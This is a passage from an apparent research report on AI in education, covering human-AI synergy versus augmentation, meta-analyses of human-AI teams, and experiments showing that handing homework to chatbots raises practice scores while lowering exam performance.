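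| Self-regulation | Observes | Starts actions unprompted | Reflecting the learner's own regulation |

The timing of each handover is a likely weak point. A child who takes control before she can judge her own progress may stop practising too early, but she won't learn to judge it if she never takes control. The design is also an example of what this report calls internalisation, since by the last stage the child regulates her own learning and the program only monitors it.

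Sanna Järvelä's group at the University of Oulu adds an AI agent to groups of students. *MAI*, by Edwards, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a speech agent that uses rules to decide when to prompt learners, without waiting for a question, to make them more aware of their own thinking. According to the University of Oulu's *Hybrid intelligence ensures that AI does not replace learning*, the agent coached 7th graders in physics at one school for a month. The students said that it helped them solve problems together and that they remembered things better after it had challenged them. However, students are not very good judges of what they will remember, and the university's account gives no test scores.

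Some assistive devices for people with cognitive or psychiatric conditions are even more tightly coupled to their users. Vold and Hernández-Orallo's *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* describes two research prototypes as perhaps the best clinical examples of AI extenders at the time. COACH observed people with dementia during activities at home, learned from their actions and played recorded cues that varied in detail. Solo used automated planning to help people with cognitive impairments, and their caregivers, manage the day. A wrong estimate is more serious here than in a classroom, because someone who relies on a device to remember the next step may be unable to tell that it has prompted the wrong one.

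Vold and Hernández-Orallo also imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, whose glasses label objects, warn her of hazards, recognise her family and help her find her way. She would lose the whole benefit if she took the glasses off. This isn't a fault in the glasses, as it might be in a maths tutor, because nobody expects her to do without them eventually. Vold and Hernández-Orallo exclude augmented reality that cures a phobia from their definition, because the effect is permanent. They also exclude a robotic therapist that someone sees occasionally, because the person and the robot are not coupled.

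They add that an extender must do more than turn inputs into outputs, as an online translator does. It must hold states that the person creates and can reach at any time. A chatbot with lasting memory comes closer to this than one that starts fresh in every conversation. It saves notes about its user, for instance that she is preparing for a statistics exam and confuses variance with standard deviation, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Digital Andy's application supplied passages from Clark's work in a similar way. The underlying network stays the same, but the assistant adjusts to its user, which partly answers Cukurova's complaint about systems that can't update. The notes can also go out of date. If the student has since learned the difference, the assistant may keep explaining it until she finds and deletes the note.

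### Hybrid intelligence, and what researchers have built since 2024

Designers of such systems often describe their goal as hybrid intelligence. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for it. The human and the AI do the task collectively, so that what each does depends on the other. Together they achieve something neither could have achieved alone. Each also improves over time by learning from the other, so researchers have to measure what both learn as well as the joint result.

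Dellermann and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned from the moves of human experts, reached superhuman strength, and then played moves that professionals had not imagined, which changed how they played. This is a good example of people and AI learning from each other, but a poor one of the two doing better together than either does alone. The professionals were AlphaGo's opponents, and nothing in the story suggests that a professional and AlphaGo together would have beaten AlphaGo.

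In 2024, Cukurova found little substantial work on hybrid intelligence in education, though some was already under way. CORDIS's *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation* describes Molenaar's project as developing a new adaptive learning system. The project's third reporting period ran from February 2024 to July 2025. *FLoRA* (2025) presents a software engine for learning that a student and an AI regulate together. Nguyen (2025) proposes this shared regulation as the core process of hybrid intelligence. In *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning*, Zhang and Lin (2026) designed a generative AI system for student groups and restricted it to helping students regulate their own work, such as by organising goals and monitoring progress.

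So prototypes now exist, though *FLoRA* describes progress on such tools as slow, and attributes this to the difficulty of building systems that share control flexibly and to too little collaboration between AI developers, cognitive scientists and educators. There are also signs that AI may change how groups work in ways its designers did not want. Education researchers distinguish *socially shared* regulation, in which a group plans and monitors its work collectively, from *co-regulation*, in which one learner temporarily supports another's. *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (2026) reports a shift from the first to a hybrid form of the second when groups work with AI. If the AI always checks whether the group is on track, students may get less practice at doing so themselves.

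To show that a prototype meets the rest of the definition, researchers must compare the pair with the learner alone and with the AI alone. Education researchers rarely make the second comparison, and most of the evidence on it comes from other fields.

### What it takes for a pair to beat both its parts

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes synergy from human augmentation. Synergy, which others call complementarity, means the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Human augmentation means only that the person does better with the AI than without it. Augmentation is enough if the law or ethics requires a human to decide. Otherwise, a pair without synergy does no better than the stronger of the two working alone.

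Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions separately:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 25 | 5 |

The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 85. Now the person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. Assume that the pair gets a question right when both were right and wrong when both were wrong. Everything then depends on the other 35 questions. Let *a* be how often the person adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and *k* how often they keep their own when only they are right. The pair scores

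60 + 25*a* + 10*k*

If *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, the pair scores 60 + 20 + 5 = 85. That is 15 points more than the person would score alone, a large augmentation, but there is no synergy because the AI alone would also score 85. The person gained the pair five questions that the AI got wrong, but lost it five that the AI got right.

At *k* = 0.5, the pair beats the person alone when *a* exceeds 0.2, and beats the AI alone when *a* exceeds 0.8. If *a* is 0.6 or lower, the pair can't beat the AI even if the person never gives up a correct answer.

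Following the AI often also isn't enough. If someone can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in a fixed share *p* of disagreements, then *a* = *p* and *k* = 1 − *p*. Their score is 70 + 15*p*, which reaches 85 only when they always follow it. Synergy therefore requires the person to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The person in the example does this, adopting 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its incorrect ones where they were right themselves, but the difference isn't large enough for synergy.

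The total can hide this skill, because someone who copies every answer also scores 85. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out more generally that team accuracy can't show whether people adopt correct advice more often or have become better at telling it from incorrect advice. Researchers therefore also measure the two rates separately. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI systems that explain their advice, calls the counterparts of *a* and *k* "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". It describes a study in which explanations affected the first rate but had no significant effect on the second. *k* may interest teachers more, because a student needs some knowledge of the subject to keep a correct answer when a fluent program disagrees.

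### How often people and AI achieve synergy

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether human-AI pairs outperform both the person and the AI working alone, using 106 experiments that measured all three and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Most of these experiments predate chatbots, and few used generative AI.

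In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, human-AI pairs did 0.27 SD worse than the better partner working alone. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the pairs did 0.19 SD better. With only 34 results for creation tasks, the true gain could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

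Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the pairs outperformed both by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI by 0.54 SD. One study used the same design for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

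Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling a program that is right 73% of the time. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the formula, in which both *a* and *k* depend on the person's judgement.

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new meta-analysis restricted to generative AI, which shares almost no studies with the old one. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and will keep doing so as new studies appear. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 SD. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse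 than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 SD, or by 0.20 SD without the outlying experiments.

The analysis gives stronger evidence for augmentation than for the lack of synergy, which rests on just 54 experiments. But smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can be a sign that small studies finding little of it went unpublished. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it are older than those people use now.

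Two of the newer findings concern how to design these systems. Pairs that divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, showed more augmentation and more synergy than pairs that did not. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work, and no significant effect. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave explanations, which had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

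*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy. It tested people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on general knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. The AI got 68.9% of the questions right, and the people, by majority vote, got 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always picking the correct answer when either side had it would have scored about 78%. An automatic rule that chose between the answers based on each side's confidence scored 69.3%, hardly better than the AI alone.

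Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, selected tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with the AI's than another AI's errors did, which is a reason to pair an AI with a person even if a second AI would be as accurate.

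Shi and colleagues then showed people the AI's three most likely answers, each with a short rationale. The groups' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the AI got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by less than one point, to 61.7%. The comparison between people with and without help was observational, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the changes. But the results are what we would expect if advice raises *a* and lowers *k*. People would then correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, and those corrections are the only way they can improve on its score.

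### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

One of the largest recent experiments with students shows how far augmentation can go, and how little we can learn from it about synergy. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. The researchers were mainly from Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI, which makes the product they tested. In November 2025 they randomly assigned whole classes to one of four conditions: ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training was a game in which students practised explaining why a cause has its effect and when it would not. Students without the training played a similar game without instruction or feedback.

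Every student then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could reach more alumni. Trained master's students graded the advice from 1 to 5 on two standard marketing criteria. The students with neither ChatGPT nor training averaged about 2.1. ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points and brought the advice closer to that of three experts. The training did not raise the score.

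The training did change what students wrote. They explained mechanisms more often, by about 0.55 SD, and stated conditions under which their ideas would fail more often, by about 0.85 SD. Their ideas were also more varied and differed more from those of other students. Graders rewarded variety within an answer, but their criteria favoured conventional advice, so they tended to give lower marks to answers that explained mechanisms, stated conditions for failure or differed from other students' proposals. Students with both ChatGPT and the training kept the greater variety of ideas and also got the higher scores.

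The experiment had no condition in which ChatGPT wrote the advice by itself, so we can't tell from the results whether there was synergy or the students made ChatGPT's work worse. The students also didn't take a later test without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that about half of the gain came from clearer, richer and better organised text and half from the substance of the advice. They say they don't know whether students learned any of that substance or just got it from ChatGPT.

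OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company's summary, is more confident. It says students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", because they still had to choose what to ask and what to submit. But a student can do both by pasting in the question and copying out the reply, and the paper itself states that the design doesn't trace how students thought. The researchers also randomised 13 classes rather than 1,053 individuals, so each condition contained only three or four classes, and a good teacher or a lively class could affect the results for a whole condition. The effect of ChatGPT is probably too large for this to explain, but the smaller differences deserve more caution.

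### What happens when the AI is much stronger

The person in the worked example could add at most 10 points to the AI's 85, because they were right on only 10 of the questions it got wrong. This maximum shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose the same person, who scores 70 alone, works with an AI that scores 97. Both are right on 68 questions, only the AI on 29, and only the person on 2. The pair scores 68 + 29*a* + 2*k*.

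With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5 as before, the pair scores about 92. The person has gained 22 points instead of 15, but the pair is 5 points worse than the AI. The AI makes three errors, and the person can correct only two of them, because the person is also wrong on the third. Even someone who always corrects those two has to adopt the AI's answer in more than 93% of the cases where only the AI is right for the pair to beat the AI. So as the AI gets stronger, augmentation grows while synergy turns into a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results also show that where the AI was the stronger partner, people gained more from it, but the pair fell short of it.

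*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result from a mathematical model of people who use advice imperfectly. In the model, synergy is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. When the person's information overlaps little with the AI's, any AI not yet good enough to replace them produces synergy. As the overlap increases, the range of AI ability that produces synergy narrows, because a weak AI does more harm than good when people misuse its advice, and the AI becomes good enough to replace them sooner. A person who knows things the AI doesn't, such as what happened in yesterday's lesson, can therefore keep contributing for longer as AI improves than someone who has only learned from the same books.

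*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, which it calls the default trajectory, there will be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. This conclusion may be premature, because most experiments have tested a loose arrangement in which the AI recommends and the person decides. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis worked this way. These experiments provide much less evidence about a person who thinks with an AI sentence by sentence (A[E]) than about a team of two (A + E). The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, where coupling might matter most. But even in a tightly coupled system, a person has very few errors to correct if the AI could do the whole task alone and is nearly always right.

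This creates a conflict for learners that professionals don't have. A student with the stronger AI gets the best joint score, 97, by accepting everything it suggests, unless she can already recognise its rare mistakes. To learn to recognise them, she has to practise solving the problems herself, and while she practises, her joint score will be lower than if she had copied the AI's answers.

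## How handing work to AI reduces learning

When students hand their work to an AI, the work usually gets better, but they usually learn less from it. For example, a student who solves 2x² − 5x − 3 = 0 on her own has to remember a method, work out how to apply it, and find her mistake if the answer doesn't fit the equation. If she pastes the equation into a chatbot and copies the solution, she does none of this. Her homework will probably look neater and earn a higher mark, but she will remember less of the method when she sits an exam without the chatbot.

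Handing work to AI is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Other examples are writing notes, typing into a calculator and using a search engine (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). Offloading is often sensible. Someone who writes a shopping list wants the groceries and has no reason to memorise the list. Homework is different because teachers set it for the thinking students do to reach the answers.

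### Why effortful practice builds lasting knowledge

Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students either reread a passage or try to recall it. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered slightly more, but after a week the students who had practised recall remembered more. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) count homework as this kind of practice, because students have to produce answers and not just look at them. They cite Roediger and Karpicke's study and a 2013 review by Dunlosky and colleagues, which ranked practice testing among the most effective ways to learn.

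Students also learn by explaining a step to themselves, because this forces them to connect it with what they already know. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which active engagement led to deeper understanding and more durable memory than passive study. Mistakes also help if students correct them, because students learn that they have misunderstood something and have to find out what.

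However, AI can save people effort without harming their learning if the effort wasn't teaching them anything. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. In a pilot, developers without AI lost a lot of time to basic syntax that had nothing to do with the library, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment. In that experiment, some of the developers with AI retyped its code by hand while others pasted it. Retyping took longer, but both groups did about equally well on a quiz afterwards.

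If people do worse on a test after using an AI, there are several possible reasons:

- **Missed practice:** they never learned what the comparison group learned.
- **Lost ability:** they can no longer do something they could do before.
- **Lower motivation:** they could solve the problems but don't try as hard.
- **A contrast effect:** ordinary work feels slow and difficult just after a helpful tool has disappeared.
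- **Less time:** they finished sooner and so studied less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, distinguish this from learning less in the same amount of time.

The distinction matters because a contrast effect might wear off by the next day, while a gap left by missed practice lasts until the student fills it.

### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

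*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

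The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more careful instructions. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, and the model was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

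| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. GPT Tutor behaved like a pure extender by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, because its whole benefit disappeared when students no longer had it. GPT Base fits the "or more than" part of the definition, because its users scored lower on the exam than students who had never had it.

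The students without AI probably got useful practice that many GPT Base users missed. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" A contrast effect from losing the AI is an unlikely explanation. The students with GPT Tutor lost a far more helpful tool just before the exam, so the effect should have been at least as large for them, but they did no worse than students without AI. The AI also didn't shorten anyone's lesson, and there is no reason to think that students forgot maths they had known that morning.

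Another possibility is that GPT Base taught students the wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right 51% of the time. Its errors on a practice problem greatly reduced students' scores on that problem but had much less effect on their scores on the matching exam problem, so the researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a "crutch". Their estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the exam loss would have remained if GPT Base had never made a mistake. But the estimate of that remaining loss is too imprecise to rule out zero, so wrong answers may have mattered more than the researchers suggest.

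We also can't tell which of GPT Tutor's safeguards protected the students. It had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, and the experiment didn't test either feature alone. Later researchers have varied such features more narrowly, for example by changing whether chess learners could request tips.

The students didn't notice the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Their practice scores would also have misled their teachers. Both programs narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

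### The mistakes that learners never fix

Shen and Tamkin's experiment, mentioned earlier, shows in more detail what AI users skip, because the researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens. The participants were 52 developers, and those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. All of them had more than a year's experience with the programming language Python, and none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

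The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took the quiz without AI. The group with AI finished the programs about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed the second program, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

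The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Many errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without waiting for it to finish. Developers without AI made many more of these, and fixing them required understanding ideas that the quiz later tested. The largest difference in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this analysis, but the results are what we would expect if people learn by correcting their own mistakes.

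How the developers used the AI also varied a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
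| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These figures suggest that spending less time doesn't explain why AI users learned less. The slowest group had the lowest scores. The seven who asked only about concepts took as long as those who gradually handed over the coding, and scored 30 points higher. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so some may have kept asking it to fix their code because they were lost. The groups are also tiny, so an average such as the 86% from two people means very little. The seven who asked about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI, so there is no sign that even careful use improved learning.

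Nobody in this experiment knew Trio beforehand, so nobody lost an ability, and Riva and colleagues would call this never-skilling. A contrast effect seems unlikely to explain much, because the quiz was a different kind of task from the programming and both groups found the quiz about equally difficult.

Motivation is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the researchers told participants that a quiz would follow but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and didn't need Trio for their jobs. Handing the work to AI was a reasonable response to the instructions. Some participants with access to AI said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. People with deadlines at work might behave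 similarly, but a student who wants to learn might not.

The quiz had no questions that required writing code, so we don't know which group could have written a new Trio program alone. The quiz also came right after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment doesn't settle whether such a score predicts long-term skill. The true effect may also be quite different from 0.74 SD. In a pilot with just 20 people, it was 1.7 SD. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens.

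In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Goedecke compares the design with that of a more famous experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions as they wrote, and more trouble recalling their own essays. Many news reports took this as evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain.

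The results don't support that. If ChatGPT writes much of an essay, we would expect the user's brain to do less at the time. Only the last session, in which people switched conditions, could provide evidence of a lasting change, and just 18 people took part in it. Those who gave up ChatGPT were also writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already done so in three sessions. Liu and colleagues list the experiment among those with small samples. The finding about recall is more relevant to learning, and it fits the view that people remember less of what they didn't write themselves.

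### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments, with 1,222 American adults recruited online, to test whether AI also makes people less willing to persist. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The whole task took participants only 10 to 15 minutes.

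Participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, because a wrong answer wasn't penalized and pay didn't depend on the score.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without help: AI group / comparison group | Skipped: AI group / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
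| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 with AI. This left more weak performers in the AI group, which would have lowered the group's score even if the AI had no effect.

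The second experiment excluded people based on a short test given before anyone used the AI. The effect on correct answers fell from 0.42 SD to 0.19 SD but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, even though this was the largest experiment. The reading experiment found clear effects on both correct answers and skipping. So the evidence that people got fewer answers right is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often.

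Skipping can't account for the whole difference in correct answers. On the problems they attempted, people who had used AI got about 79% right in the second experiment, compared with 83% in the comparison group. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%. These are rough calculations from the averages, but they suggest that the AI group was less accurate as well as less persistent.

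Adults don't lose the ability to add fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group had just warmed up on a series of similar problems, and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the AI group had barely started thinking about fractions. This is another case of missed practice, though most participants had learned the skill years before.

A contrast effect could also have played a part. One of the explanations that Liu and colleagues propose is that after an AI has finished tasks in seconds, people expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than it otherwise would. In the second experiment, they gave the comparison group a sidebar too, with three worked solutions that participants had already seen, and took it away at the same moment. This controlled for the surprise of a changing screen, but not for the loss of something useful.

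If they are right, the feeling might fade within an hour, or it might return every time someone uses an AI and build into a habit. Liu and colleagues warn that daily use over months or years could have profound effects that are hard to reverse. They didn't test anyone again, even a day later, so this warning is a guess.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later got 65% of the problems right on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But those who said they hadn't used the AI at all got 89%, even though the comparison group hadn't used AI either. This gap suggests that people who chose to work alone were more able or more motivated, in ways that three easy questions beforehand didn't reveal. The people who asked for hints may have differed from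 those who asked for answers in the same way, so their higher scores don't establish that asking for hints is harmless.

### Homework that takes too little time

Strömberg and colleagues studied what happens when students use AI for months without being taught how. They obtained up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in a county in central China. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

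Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each student's scores changed after the student adopted AI, then subtracted the change over the same period among students who never adopted it. This difference equals the effect of AI if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without it. That is plausible because their average scores were nearly identical in the months before adoption.

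Six months after students adopted AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%. Among students who had adopted AI at least two years earlier, scores fell by 24% on the high-school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam.

These losses are very large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (SD), a figure that is so high partly because an average over seven or nine subjects varies less between students than a score in one subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues describe their results as similar in size to the 17% loss in the Turkish experiment, but in SD the Turkish loss was only about a quarter as large as the Chinese loss in maths, because the Turkish scores were much more spread out.

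The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, and they had very high homework scores but very low exam scores. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and better on the homework. These slower AI users had not been stronger students before they adopted AI.

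The fast finishers seem to have copied their answers, but Strömberg and colleagues inferred this from the scores and the time between opening and submitting an assignment, without observing it directly. They caution that the link between homework time and exam scores may not be causal. A student with strict parents, for example, might both take longer over homework and study more in general. Making the fast finishers spend longer on homework might therefore do little to raise their exam scores.

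The time they saved, between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, is also too small to explain the losses by itself. It was 5–6% of students' total study time, while exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues think students learn more from an hour of homework than from an average hour of study, because homework makes them retrieve what they have learned. The researchers add that these students probably handed over other schoolwork too, and may have learned less from lessons because they hadn't practised the earlier material.

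Some students may have begun using AI because they had already stopped caring about school, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such a large fall over six months almost never happened without AI, with only five cases among students who weren't using it. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if many students had suddenly lost interest in school, most of the large falls should have been among non-users. This is a good reply, though the study still depends on teenagers' reports of when they started using AI. Their teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they did.

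The timing of the losses fits missed practice better than other explanations. Scores on monthly exams, which cover recent lessons, reached their lowest point after about six months. The full loss on entrance exams, which cover several years of work, took about two years to appear. We would expect this pattern if students failed to learn new material but kept most of what they already knew. If AI had weakened their general ability or willingness to try in exams, entrance scores should have fallen as quickly as monthly ones. A contrast effect is also implausible, since these students sat exams without AI every month and knew what to expect.

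Scores fell by 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. They fell by 24% among the third of students with the highest earlier scores, compared with 16% among the lowest third. Losses ranged from 9% in Chinese to an average of 27% in the social sciences, which experiments on AI and learning have mostly ignored. The loss five months after adoption shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Students or teachers may have been adapting, although a loss of 16% is still large.

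### Where the four studies agree and differ

| Study | Use of AI before the test | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (GPT Base) | Practice period of a 90-minute lesson | 0.2 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | 0.19 to 0.42 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | 0.74 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | 6 to 10 months | 0.84 SD in maths |

In all four studies, the comparison group did the work that AI users could hand over, and then took a test of the same or closely related skills. So missed practice can explain at least part of every result. The best evidence for lower motivation comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments, but a contrast effect is also hardest to rule out there. Reduced study time matters most in the results from China. Rismanchian and colleagues also found shorter study times and poorer retention when they analysed records from an online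 maths platform.

None of the four studies shows that people lastingly lost an ability they had before using AI. The students in China fell behind their classmates, but each monthly exam covered new material, so their lower scores don't mean they had forgotten what they learned earlier. The closest evidence of a loss comes from Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where people who had asked the AI for answers scored 10 points lower than on the test they took before using it. But they took the later test only minutes afterward, and the first test consisted of easy problems.

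Longer use of AI doesn't always mean a larger loss of learning. Half an hour with an AI lowered the developers' scores by nearly as many standard deviations as several months lowered the Chinese students' maths scores. The likely reason is what the tests covered. The developers' quiz covered only a library they had first seen that day, so anyone who let the AI write the code missed nearly all the practice they were going to get. The Turkish students had already studied their topics in earlier lessons, and their teachers had just reviewed the material, so they had less to lose by skipping the practice.

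The studies also differ in how easily people could get answers. In the three experiments, every assistant except GPT Tutor would write out a full solution on request, and the losses appeared within minutes. The Chinese students had to work out for themselves how to use general chatbots for their homework, and their scores declined over about six months. GPT Tutor was the only system in the four studies that researchers had designed to withhold answers, and its users did no worse than students without AI.

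## How AI explanation can increase learning

AI can also help people learn more than they would without it. Suppose a student is reading about CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and can't see why it sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place. Without AI, she might search the web, skim a few pages written for biologists and give up. With a chatbot, she can ask for an explanation at her own level, then ask about whatever she still doesn't follow, so she learns more in the same time. If the chatbot also saves her time writing, she can spend that time reading.

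Careful use of AI doesn't always increase learning. Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor left exam scores unchanged, and the software developers who asked their assistant only about concepts did no better on the quiz than developers without AI. Students who finish sooner with AI may simply stop studying, so to find out whether explanation makes study more productive, researchers need to give everyone the same amount of time.

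### Thirty-five minutes with or without ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes did this in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student learned about one of three unfamiliar subjects, chosen at random: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR. They got about 30% of the questions right on a short test beforehand. They then had up to 35 minutes to study the subject and write an essay of about 500 words.

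All the students received an introductory text and could search the web. Half of them, again chosen at random, could also use an ordinary ChatGPT account that was already open in their browser. It ran GPT-4o and had no special instructions for tutoring. The other half could not use AI.

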